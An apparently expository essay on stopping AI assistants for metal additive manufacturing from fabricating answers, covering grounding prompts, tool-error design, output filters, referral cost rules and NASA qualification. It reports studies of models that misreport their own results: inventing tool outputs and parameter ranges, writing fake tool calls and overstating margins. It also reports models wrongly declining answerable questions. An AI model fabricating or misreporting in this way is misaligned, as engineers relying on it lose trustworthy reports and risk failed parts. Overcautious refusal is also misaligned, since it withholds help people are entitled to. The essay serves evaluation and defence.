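When the models received the material without instructions on how to use it, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. Haiku still answered all the covered parts, while Llama wrongly withheld an answer on 7% of them.

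This is a large effect for very little work, though the rate without the instruction may be different for alloys. For Haiku, that rate ranged from 40% to 97% across the five questions.

Most of the remaining errors overstated the source. For example, material stating that "most programmes require 6.5" became an answer that the required score is 6.5. A defect assistant could make the same error with an alloy in its knowledge base. Suppose an entry records that slowing the laser to 600 mm/s removed balling from most tracks in one study. An answer that 600 mm/s prevents balling goes beyond that entry, even though the alloy, remedy and number all match.

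AgentAM, the assistant for 316L steel, has exaggerated its own results in this way. In one transcript that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani reproduce, it recommended a setting with a melt pool 146 micrometres deep and called that depth well within the range for reliable bonding. Its formulas predict lack of fusion below 137 micrometres, so the margin was only 9 micrometres.

The measured frequency of such errors depends heavily on the judge. With Haiku as judge, 2% of the covered parts in Haiku's answers and 8% of those in Llama's contained an added claim, even with the instruction. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. The comparison between the models also changed. Without the instruction, Haiku's share of correctly handled parts was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's with Haiku as judge (95% interval 1 to 19), but 2 points lower with Sonnet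 as judge, a difference too small to tell the models apart. The benefit of the instruction depends less on the judge. With Sonnet as judge, unsupported claims on uncovered parts still fell from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

An instruction that works today may not work next week. Mohammadi found that the verdicts on one case agreed nine times out of ten in runs at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. Six days later, three new runs all gave the opposite answer.

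### Missing and misleading evidence

When the material doesn't mention part of a question, the gap is easy to notice. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared this situation with a harder one, using general-knowledge questions and three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the other, one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, for a question about who sang a particular song, Setiawan took a passage about the singer Tami Lynn and changed her name to Anne Archer.

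The models were told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Telling the models to reason about the evidence before answering reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%.

A question about an uncovered alloy can resemble either condition. If the search finds nothing relevant to AlSi10Mg, a simple instruction will probably be enough. If it finds persuasive passages about another alloy, this is closer to Setiawan's misleading condition, though not quite as bad. Nothing in the passage about Anne Archer reveals the error, but a paper on 7075 usually names the alloy somewhere, so the model may be able to detect the mismatch. Removing passages labelled with the wrong alloy before the model receives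 them would reduce the second case to the first, which is easier to handle.

Setiawan also tried asking each question a second time without the passages and abstaining if the two answers conflicted. This cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the models' correct answers from good passages. Setiawan presents the check as a diagnostic, not a finished remedy. It would suit a curated knowledge base especially badly because it would reject any entry that contradicted the model's general knowledge, and correcting that knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a knowledge base.

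Strict instructions can also make a model withhold answers that its material supports. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, told 15 models, mostly from 2025, to answer from supplied documents and to admit when the evidence was missing. On the English questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, 96.7%, at declining when it should, but it also declined 37.0% of the questions that the documents did answer. GPT-5 scored 93.3% and wrongly declined only 9.3%. A developer can therefore get most of the caution with far fewer wrongly declined questions by choosing the right model, although these percentages are rough because there were only 54 answerable questions.

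An instruction to use only the supplied material can suppress general knowledge completely. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with this instruction, supplying three true but irrelevant passages with each question. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it answered correctly without passages. Thakur and colleagues also found that a prompt restricting models to the supplied context made them decline many answerable questions.

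That might be too strict for a defect assistant. If the knowledge base covered only steel, an engineer with round pores in AlSi10Mg would get no suggestion to dry the powder. AgentAM allows general knowledge as long as the assistant labels it, which makes the boundary harder to enforce.

### AgentAM with its tools connected

AgentAM is instructed to use its tools for every quantitative answer and never to estimate model outputs itself. It must also point out any input that is outside the range of the simulations or that the formulas don't take into account. The tools run on a separate server, which rejects any alloy other than 316L.

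To test this, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote 145 prompts in 14 categories and ran each one five times, for 725 runs. They compared the answers with results they got by calling the same tools directly. The benchmark therefore measures how well the language model uses its tools, and a perfect score would not mean that the formulas predict defects in real parts.

For 316L, the model reported a volume of spatter (droplets thrown out of the melt pool) in 385 runs and a defect type in 344, and all of these reports matched the tool's output. When engineers asked for the best setting under certain constraints and such a setting existed, all 65 recommendations met the constraints.

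The assistant did less well when a request was impossible or vague. It passed 80% of 30 runs with impossible constraints. One prompt required a power below 160 watts, the lowest power in the simulations, and in some runs the assistant recommended 160 watts without making clear that this broke the limit. It passed 68% of runs with ambiguous questions. When asked whether 0.5 joules per millimetre is safe, it sometimes answered yes without explaining what it meant by safe, although its formulas predict both defect-free tracks and balling at about that energy.

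The assistant's perfect record of withholding 316L numbers for other alloys covers only 25 runs, too few to establish a low failure rate. If the assistant failed with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)²⁵

This equals 5% when p is about 11%. So at 95% confidence (one-sided), the true rate could be as high as about one request in nine.

Even that limit is valid only if the 25 runs were independent, and they weren't, because they were five prompts repeated five times. If repeats of a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only five independent observations, and the limit would rise to 45%. The right figure is probably between the two. A test with 25 different prompts would have taken the same number of runs and given more information.

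The test also defined success narrowly, passing any answer that did not present 316L numbers as predictions for the other alloy. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani did not check whether any general advice about the other alloy was right, so an answer with a bad but clearly labelled scan speed for AlSi10Mg could have passed.

### What the tools return

AgentAM's most instructive failure was misstating its own limits. Its formulas cover 160 to 430 watts and 100 to 1,500 mm/s, and ten of the prompts asked about settings outside these ranges. In all 50 runs of these prompts, the assistant disclosed that the server had moved the setting to the nearest limit, but in eight it also gave a false range, such as 160 to 240 watts or 100 to 2,000 mm/s.

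The tool had returned only one end of the range, the limit it used, so the language model filled in the other. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani changed the tool to return the whole range, left the model and its instructions unchanged, and repeated the 50 runs. Every answer then gave the correct range.

The two language models that graded the original runs missed two of the eight false ranges, which a text search found. A reader would probably miss them too, since a range of 160 to 240 watts looks as plausible as the true one.

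Whether a tool reports its failures clearly can make an even bigger difference. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance or a stock level. The tool never returned a usable value. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it invented a value, passed on the unusable content as if it were the value, or gave a false reason for declining. Under a typical system prompt, the results for 86 requests of each type were:

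| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message (server fault or timeout) | 0.0% |
| "OK", with a response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with data that lacked the requested field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with corrupted text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

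Many databases return an empty list with a normal status when a search finds nothing. In a defect assistant, returning an error would be safer when the knowledge base has no entry for AlSi10Mg, as AgentAM's server does. Given the false ranges, the error should probably also include details such as which alloys the knowledge base covers and that it has no settings for this one. Otherwise the model may guess when the engineer asks for them.

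In tests with tools, Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% by telling the model to begin each answer with a line declaring whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Two other instructions, which told the model to check the tool's data but didn't give it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 4.5% and 6.5%. A model seems less likely to fill in missing data itself when it has a standard way to report a failure.

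Software can also read the line, so a developer could block any answer that omits it. In the benchmark, when the line declared failure, the answer below it was honest more than 99% of the time, while answers without the line contained fabrications nearly half the time. However, every tool response in the benchmark was unusable, so the results don't show how often the model would declare a failure when the data were fine. A defect assistant can avoid that problem because the software that looks up the coverage record already has the result and can write the line itself.

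### AgentAM without its tools

A clear error message helps only if the tools are running. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani removed the tools and repeated all 145 prompts, five times each, under three system prompts. The first was AgentAM's normal prompt. The second gave the model only its role as an assistant for 316L settings. The third added an instruction to disclose when no predictive model was available and not to invent model outputs. The table covers the 505 runs that asked for predictions or settings.

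| Response | Normal prompt | Role only | Role and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a fake tool call | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Presented an answer as the output of a model or database | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Gave another prediction or recommendation without disclosing the missing model | 2.4% | 85.6% | 15.6% |
| Disclosed the missing model, then estimated anyway | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.5% |
| Disclosed the missing model and stopped | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
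| None of these | 4.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

The fake tool calls were partly a result of the set-up. The normal prompt told the model to use tools that were no longer available, so it wrote out the calls as text. In most of these runs it then stopped, and an engineer would have seen a few lines of code instead of advice. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that such behaviour depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, made real tool calls in 61% of runs with one interface and 93.5% with another. The 92.3% figure would probably differ in another assistant.

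The answers under the role-only prompt are more worrying because they look normal. An engineer who received a hedged prediction for 316L would have no reason to suspect that the simulations had been disconnected.

With the third prompt, about 80% of answers disclosed the missing model, but seven in eight of those still gave estimates. This seems to conflict with Mohammadi's results, where a similar instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims. The wording may explain the difference. Mohammadi told the models not to answer from their own knowledge, whereas Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani told theirs not to invent model outputs. An estimate that the model openly presents as its own arguably follows the second instruction. A developer who doesn't want estimates should therefore prohibit them explicitly.

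The prompts about other alloys were an exception. Under the normal system prompt, none of those 25 runs contained a fabrication, even without tools. So the server's error message can't be the only reason the connected assistant also did well on them. The normal prompt describes the assistant as one for 316L, which doesn't fit a question about AlSi10Mg. The model invented results when the question was about 316L and so fit the description.

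In these runs, the more dangerous request concerned the covered alloy after its data had disappeared, which counts against the simple view that assistants fabricate because they are asked about uncovered alloys. But AgentAM is an easy case, since its prompt names a single steel. An assistant that covers 40 alloys has a less obvious boundary, and an engineer may ask about cracks without naming the alloy. AgentAM did not point out that the EOS M290 printer was outside its formulas, so it can miss a less obvious gap even with its tools connected.

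### Checking the answer before the engineer sees it

The third approach is a filter that does not depend on the language model following instructions. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote one that checks an answer whenever no tool has returned a usable result. It blocks the answer if it contains a fake tool call, a spatter volume or a melt-pool dimension in micrometres. They applied it to the saved answers from the runs without tools.

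Under the normal prompt, the filter blocked 620 of 755 answers, including all 612 that contained fake tool calls. It missed 49 answers to requests for predictions or settings. Most of these contained false statements without units, such as an invented range or a made-up "spatter index".

The filter did much worse under the role-only prompt, where it caught 14% of the answers that didn't disclose the missing model. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added rules against giving any value for spatter, melt-pool size, density, porosity or roughness, or recommending any pair of power and speed, without stating that no model was available. The new version caught 62%. They wrote these rules after seeing how the first version did on the same set of answers, so the new version might catch a smaller share in a new set.

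Under the prompt that required disclosure, even the new version caught only 11%. Most of the remaining answers gave a verdict in words, such as that a setting should be fine. The researchers tried a rule against such verdicts, but it would have blocked 17 of 29 legitimate answers. The rules they kept blocked none of the 29, although a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

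These figures make it possible to compare an instruction with a filter, and to see what happens when a developer uses both:

| | No filter | Expanded filter |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 90% | 34% |
| Role and disclosure | 16% | 14% |

Each figure is the approximate share of requests that would get an undisclosed general-knowledge answer. The instruction alone did better than the filter alone, and adding the filter to the instruction helped very little. The last figure would be 6% if the filter had still caught 62%, but the instruction had already removed most of the answers that the filter could recognise. Developers therefore can't estimate the combined effect of two safeguards by multiplying their separate failure rates.

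The filter also doesn't run once a tool has returned a usable result. AgentAM's unworkable advice for 400 watts and 800 mm/s would have got through because the same answer contained a genuine prediction of balling.

Software can check a mixed answer by comparing every number in it with the tools' results. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes such a check for AI agents that plan changes to genomes. Three models worked on four tasks each, and every number in their plans matched a tool result. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed, although it left most of the required fields unaddressed. But an answer with no numbers passes automatically, so this check would also miss AgentAM's bad advice about 400 watts. It would also pass an answer that recommended a speed for aluminium after the assistant had looked it up for steel. To catch this error, the software would have to store the alloy with each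 number and compare both.

Separating the tools from the language model does not always prevent invented numbers, though some developers regard it as enough protection. AgentAM has this separation, and its language model still invented ranges while the tools were working. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes a manufacturing assistant with much the same separation, in which all numbers come from validated models and a record shows the tool call behind each answer. The record lets an engineer check where a number came from. The paper also concludes that the assistant cannot fabricate a numerical result, but that conclusion needs a test on questions that the tools only partly answer.

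A checker can also send an answer back for correction instead of blocking it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the tools of four AI agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer presented as fact, typically because the agent accepted faulty data without retrying. A monitor that compared the agents' work with the tool outputs and told them to correct problems reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, so more than half of the fabrications remained. It also raised the share of runs that recovered correctly from 45.6% to 56.3%, which a filter that only blocks answers can't do.

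### Separate fields for separate sources

All these filters have to detect unsupported advice in prose. A developer can make this easier by having the model write curated advice and general knowledge in separate fields.

*LLM-ADAM*, the system that checks printing instructions before a build, already works partly this way. It stores the permitted range for each setting in a separate field and leaves the field empty if the manuals give no range. Its developers saw a need for this in early tests, when language models supplied ranges from memory that sometimes differed from those in the manuals. The full system classified 87.5% of 200 test prints correctly, compared with 59.5% for the best single-model version, but the test did not measure how much the empty fields contributed.

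Suppose an engineer asks an assistant that covers only 316L how to remove beads from an AlSi10Mg track. The software could handle the request as follows:

1. It looks up AlSi10Mg in the coverage record, finds nothing and returns an error that lists the covered alloys. It passes no steel passages to the language model.
2. The model receives an instruction to leave the curated field empty and to put anything it can offer from general knowledge in the other field.
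3. The software checks that the curated field is empty. If it isn't, the software deletes the contents.
4. The software adds the label to the general-knowledge field, so the label doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

The third step is much simpler than recognising bad advice in a paragraph and works equally well for numbers and words. The general-knowledge field could still contain a bad scan speed, but the engineer would see that it didn't come from the knowledge base. None of these studies tested this arrangement on alloys, so a developer would need to check that the model doesn't mention curated evidence in the wrong field.

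Separate fields don't prevent exaggeration when the alloy is covered. If the entry reports that 600 mm/s removed balling from most tracks, the model can still write in the curated field that 600 mm/s prevents balling. The software could display the original sentence from the entry beside the advice so that the engineer could notice that "most" is missing.

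## Choosing between a full answer, a partial answer and a referral

An engineer can ruin a build by following a general-knowledge answer, even if it is clearly labelled. So besides labelling these answers, a defect assistant needs a rule for when to give them and when to refer the question to a specialist or a physical test. A sensible rule compares the consequences of answering with those of referring. Under such a rule, the assistant will often give a flagged answer to one part of a question and refer the rest.

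### The cost rule

The assistant should refer a question when

p × u × L > R

where:

- p is the chance that its answer contains a harmful error
- u is the chance that nobody catches the error in time
- L is the cost of an uncaught error
- R is the cost of the referral.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer who asked in 1957 when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one and leave it to a person. He developed the answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a correct reading causes no loss, the machine should reject a character when the probability of misreading it is greater than the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. The version here adds u, because engineers often test a remedy before they rely on it.

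Suppose a referral costs $300 and a failed build costs $9,000. (All dollar figures in this section are illustrative.) If nobody catches any errors, the assistant should refer the question when its error rate is above 300 ÷ 9,000, or 3.3%. If a later inspection catches 80% of errors, the uncaught share, u, is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 300 ÷ (0.2 × 9,000), or 16.7%.

An inspection, such as cutting through a test track, has to catch the 80% of errors before the $9,000 is lost, because finding pores in the finished part doesn't recover the money. If each caught error leads to $500 of extra testing, the average error costs 0.2 × 9,000 + 0.8 × 500 = $2,200, and the threshold falls to 13.6%.

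Specialists also make mistakes, so a referral prevents only the errors above the specialist's own error rate. If that rate is 5%, each threshold rises by five percentage points, and the basic thresholds become 8.3% and 21.7%.

Flaws that inspection can't detect change the result much more. If the check before the build misses a flaw every time, u returns to 1 and the threshold drops from 16.7% back to 3.3%, even if the flaw only costs the workshop a replacement build. If the part fails in service and the failure costs $300,000, the threshold is 0.1%.

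Most wrong answers would cause a mixture of visible and hidden flaws. Suppose one error in ten leads to a hidden flaw that costs $300,000, and the rest lead to failed builds that the workshop avoids 80% of the time. The average error then costs 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 300,000 = $31,620, and the threshold is just under 1%. Hidden flaws account for about 95% of that cost, so a workshop that sets its threshold by counting failed builds would set it far too high.

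NASA-STD-6030 (NASA, 2021), a standard for 3D-printed flight hardware, also gives inspection a lot of weight. It scores each part's printing risk from a short list of questions, and a total of 5 or more counts as high risk. A part scores 5 straight away if neither inspection nor a proof test, which loads the part beyond its working load, can check it adequately.

The hardest number to obtain is p. For an uncovered alloy, a developer usually has no measured error rate, and the model's own confidence is a poor substitute. Until someone measures it, the cautious choice is to assume that p is high and base the decision on the other three numbers. The assistant can still answer many questions under this assumption, because a wrong answer to them would do less harm than a referral.

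Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026) say in their review, *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, that most approaches do not adequately address real-time validation, human oversight or uncertainty. A developer who wants a rule like this one will probably have to build it.

### Four kinds of request

Suppose an assistant covers only 316L and an engineer asks about AlSi10Mg. The engineer might want it to explain a mechanism, suggest what to inspect, give a machine setting or approve a part. The table applies the rule to each request, assuming a referral costs $300. Machine settings have three rows because the cost of a bad setting depends on how the engineer uses it.

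| Request | Cost of an uncaught error | Share caught in time | Refer above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why round pores form | $200 of wasted time | None | Never |
| Suggest what to inspect | $250 for a needless cross-section | None | Never |
| Give a setting for a few test tracks | $250 for another set of tracks | None | Never |
| Give a setting for a full build, after test tracks | $9,000 | 80% | 16.7% |
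| Give a setting for a full build, without test tracks | $9,000 | None | 3.3% |
| Approve a part for service | $300,000 | None | 0.1% |

"Never" means that even an answer that is certain to be wrong costs less than a referral.

**Explaining a mechanism** is a good use of a flagged answer. Language models are fairly good at this, and the engineer can check the explanation in a textbook. For round pores in AlSi10Mg, the assistant should describe both keyhole collapse and hydrogen from damp powder. An engineer who hears only about keyholes may turn down the laser power and go straight to a full build. The $200 figure assumes this won't happen. If it does, the mistake costs as much as a wrong setting.

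In a flagged answer, the assistant can also **suggest what to inspect**, which may be the most useful help it can offer on an unfamiliar alloy. A good suggestion helps the workshop catch more errors, including the assistant's own. For the round pores, it might suggest measuring the moisture in the powder and checking whether the pores sit at the bottom of the melt tracks, where keyholes tend to leave them. But the assistant should only add checks to the workshop's usual list. If the engineer asks which checks to skip, the assistant should refer the question, because a wrong answer could leave a crack undetected.

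**Giving a machine setting** calls for a partial answer. The assistant can propose a range of speeds for test tracks and refer the user elsewhere for the production setting. On Dong and colleagues' alloy tasks, at least half of even the best model's numerical estimates were too inaccurate for a window as narrow as 316L's. If laser settings for AlSi10Mg were no easier to estimate, at least half of the suggested speeds would be wrong, about three times the 16.7% threshold. These settings may well be easier, but the error rate would have to fall a long way to reach the threshold.

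Test tracks are cheap only if the workshop can handle the powder safely, and a workshop that has printed only steel may not be equipped for aluminium. The assistant should refer questions about storing, sieving or cleaning up a new powder to a safety specialist, no matter how much the build costs.

A request to **approve a part** calls for a referral. No plausible error rate would be low enough to justify an answer at a threshold of 0.1%. More fundamentally, approval depends on evidence about that part, which a language model can't produce. For all but the lowest-risk parts, NASA requires objective evidence that the part meets its requirements. This evidence typically includes build logs, dimensional checks, inspection for internal flaws, a proof test and tests on specimens printed in the same build. The assistant can still help by listing which of these records are missing.

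### What a referral leads to

For a non-critical part, the specialist may answer from experience or ask for a few test tracks. For flight hardware or a medical implant, the referral may begin a qualification, in which the manufacturer shows by testing that its process reliably makes sound material.

NASA ties each qualification to a specific combination of powder specification, machine, build settings and post-printing treatment. Each machine needs its own qualification for every combination it uses, recorded against its serial number. Good results with AlSi10Mg on one printer therefore don't qualify the alloy on the printer beside it, and a published paper can't qualify it on either. NASA's companion standard on equipment, revalidated in January, compares this approach with welding, where process qualification is already common practice in aerospace (NASA, 2026).

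Before qualification, the workshop has to find settings that work. It would normally begin with single tracks and then print test coupons, which are small blocks or bars made to be cut up and broken. A few dozen simulations like AgentAM's may be enough to narrow the search. NASA doesn't prescribe how to find the settings, but warns that for a new material on a new type of machine, this work can be many times larger than the qualification.

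The next step is to check density and look for cracks. For parts in NASA's two higher classes, the manufacturer cuts through the printed metal and examines at least 6 square centimetres of it at a magnification of 50 or more. The samples must include metal printed at the extremes of the permitted settings. Causes for concern include:

- unmelted powder or lack of fusion
- microscopic cracks
- keyhole defects
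- total porosity above 0.25% by volume
- any single pore larger than 100 micrometres.

A defect that has no measurable effect on strength may still mean that the settings are poorly tuned or the process is out of control.

Mechanical tests come next. Their number depends on the class of part. Class A parts are those whose failure could injure someone or end a mission, Class C parts are those whose failure would have negligible consequences, and Class B covers everything in between. The minimum numbers of specimens for a metal are:

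| Test | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling to failure at room temperature | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Fatigue over many small load cycles | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fatigue over fewer, larger cycles | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Resistance to crack growth | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling to failure at other temperatures | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 28 | 6 |

These totals leave out extra tests for builds that stop and restart and for processes with special requirements. They also apply to each laser separately, so a printer with four lasers would need at least 156 specimens for Class A. The cost of these tests doesn't belong in R, because the part needs them no matter who suggested the remedy.

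Once a manufacturing process is qualified, the manufacturer can't change it without a formal re-evaluation and approval. The fixed settings typically include laser power, scan speed and layer thickness. This restriction also applies to alloys that the knowledge base covers. Suppose an assistant correctly tells an engineer to slow the laser by 10% to remove beads from a 316L part, and the knowledge base supports this advice. If the process is already qualified, the engineer still can't enter the new speed without approval. The assistant should therefore ask whether the process is qualified before it recommends any change.

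Requalification can require less work than the original qualification. NASA allows partial requalification for minor changes to how a part is made. It also allows a reduced set of tests, 17 specimens for Class A, when a manufacturer copies an approved process to a matching machine. A new alloy can't use that route because the powder has to be identical. NASA's standard also excludes printers that adjust their own settings during a build in response to sensor readings, so an assistant that changed the laser power between layers would need a different qualification approach.

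Outside NASA's programmes, the international standard ISO/ASTM 52904 covers metal powder bed fusion for critical applications. The current edition, ISO/ASTM's *Additive manufacturing of metals* (2024), defines these as applications in which a part's failure leads to immediate threats. A draft of that edition, ISO/ASTM's *Additive manufacturing of metals* (2022), groups machine, process and part qualification under one heading, with clauses on test specimens and requalification. The previous edition, ISO/ASTM's *Additive manufacturing* (2019), gives commercial aerospace components and medical implants as examples of critical applications. It also requires the manufacturer to identify the alloy by its designation, or by its chemical composition if it has no designation, as is the case for many experimental alloys.

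The requirements for production sites in ASTM International's *Additive manufacturing* (ISO/ASTM 52920) don't depend on the material. A supplier can meet them without ever having printed AlSi10Mg, so an assistant shouldn't treat a certificate of compliance with this standard as evidence that the alloy is covered.

### Objections to flagging and referring

The most practical objection to refusing is that it withholds useful help. Itai and colleagues tested 15 models and found that, depending on the model, they wrongly declined between 2.8% and 25.9% of the questions that could be answered from the supplied documents, averaged over English and Japanese. An engineer who gets no answer may turn to a general chatbot, which will probably give a scan speed without mentioning that the workshop has no evidence for it.

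The cost rule leaves this out because it assumes that everyone the assistant refers goes to the specialist. Suppose that 30% of answers about a setting contain a harmful error. With a flag, engineers test the setting first and catch 80% of the errors, so the average answer costs 0.3 × 0.2 × 9,000 = $540. A referral to the specialist costs $300, so it looks better. But suppose the chatbot is wrong equally often, and engineers who see no warning catch only 40% of the errors. Each question that goes to the chatbot then costs 0.3 × 0.6 × 9,000 = $1,620. If half of the referred engineers use the chatbot instead, the average referral costs $960. With these figures, referral is worse than a flagged answer once more than about 18% of engineers go to the chatbot.

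This is a strong argument against bare refusals, but a weaker one against referrals that include the parts of the answer that are safe to give, such as possible mechanisms, what to inspect and a plan for test tracks. The assistant can also make the referral easier to follow by sending the specialist the question, settings and any images, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. The argument doesn't extend to approving parts, because a flagged approval from the assistant would be no more valid than one from the chatbot.

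Curated records can also be wrong or out of date, so flagging only the general-knowledge answers gives the rest a credibility they may not deserve. For example, a knowledge base may still hold the 2019 edition of ISO/ASTM 52904, which its publishers have replaced. NASA counts a machine's firmware and software versions as important to its process, so a software update can also make a recorded remedy less reliable, even if the workshop tested it last year.

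The remedy is to apply the cost rule to covered answers too, with a value of p that reflects the grade and age of the evidence. Each entry needs a review date and a note of the machine configuration it is based on, and a change of configuration should prompt a new review. When an entry turns out to be wrong, someone also has to find the other entries that depend on it. Similarly, if a qualified process proves to have a fundamental flaw, NASA requires further checks on every process that the manufacturer copied from it.

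A strong model may also have learned more about an alloy than a thin knowledge base contains. A record might contain one simulation, while the model has learned from hundreds of papers. Even a successful test build is limited evidence by aerospace standards, because NASA considers an alloy's property data mature only when they come from at least five lots of powder and ten builds. Under the cost rule, the assistant should use the model's advice if it is wrong less often than the record's, even though the record is curated.

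However, someone has to show that a better model is wrong less often. The calculation that set a limit on AgentAM's failure rate also gives the number of independent questions a model must answer without a harmful error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 16.7%, a developer needs 17 correct answers in a row, which a workshop could manage for one family of alloys. Getting below 3.3% takes 89 correct answers, and getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000, each checked against a real part. A better model is therefore unlikely to change the recommendation for part approvals, though it could do so fairly soon for test tracks and settings.

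## Wording the warning so that engineers act on it

A warning on a general-knowledge answer is useful only if it leads the engineer to act differently, for example by printing test tracks before a full build. It can convey where a statement came from, how likely it is to be right, and what to do before relying on it.

The source of the advice, the strength of its evidence and the precaution it calls for can vary independently. For example, if an assistant's knowledge base covers only 316L, its advice to dry damp AlSi10Mg powder comes from general knowledge but is well established. Its advice on balling in 316L may come from the knowledge base and still be doubtful, because only simulations support it. The right precaution also depends on what the engineer plans to do, since a bad scan speed does far more harm in a full build than in a test track.

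An engineer who reads "moderate confidence" can't tell whether the answer came from tested records or from the model's training, or what to check. One engineer may take it to mean a 50% chance of being right, and another 80%.

| What the engineer needs to know | More useful wording | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "The knowledge base has no records on AlSi10Mg." | A coverage record |
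| Likelihood | "In our tests, 14 of 20 suggested speeds for uncovered alloys gave sound tracks." | Test results |
| Next step | "Print and section three single tracks first." | A rule written by someone who knows the process |

The source is the easiest of these to state correctly, because the software has already looked the alloy up. The likelihood is the hardest.

### When a percentage is justified

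An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it labels "80%" are correct. Checking this requires many test answers. If 16 out of 20 are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92% (a 95% interval). If 160 out of 200 are correct, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%.

The tested answers also have to resemble the new one. A good record on 316L doesn't justify a percentage for an aluminium alloy, where the model may be wrong more often.

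Even a calibrated percentage may not help an engineer decide which answers to trust. If 70% of an assistant's answers are right and it labels every one "70% likely to be right", the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the engineer can't use them to tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In its review of language models, discrimination measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

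In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to get its error rate down to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, the engineer would lose more than 375 of the 750 correct ones and still receive up to about 20 wrong ones.

For most alloys outside the knowledge base, the developer should leave the percentage out. If the workshop has test results, a count such as "14 of 20" is probably better than "70%", because the engineer can see how little evidence there is.

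### How readers respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged AI answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. One of these three groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers carried a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

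People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw plain answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The general wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This difference in significance doesn't establish that the first person works better, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be close in size.

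The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made suspicion of its answers useful. The same suspicion can do harm when the system is usually right. Suppose a hedge makes engineers set aside 20% of an assistant's answers and use their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time. If the assistant is right 50% of the time, the hedge raises accuracy by 2 percentage points (0.2 × (60 − 50)). If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the hedge lowers accuracy by 7 points (0.2 × (95 − 60)). This is a good reason not to hedge answers that the knowledge base supports well.

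The exact phrase matters too. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the words that introduced it:

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
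| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean almost the same thing, but their figures are 28 percentage points apart. Some of that gap may be chance, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which would fit about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between 4% and 88% is far too large to be chance.

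"I'm not sure" was also the hedge chat models used most often in the study. If a defect assistant opened every general-knowledge answer that way, engineers might ignore its sound advice about drying powder as well as its doubtful scan speed.

A hedge is more useful on answers that are more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their own answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the accompanying explanations. The readers' confidence was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right than the models' confidence, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had.

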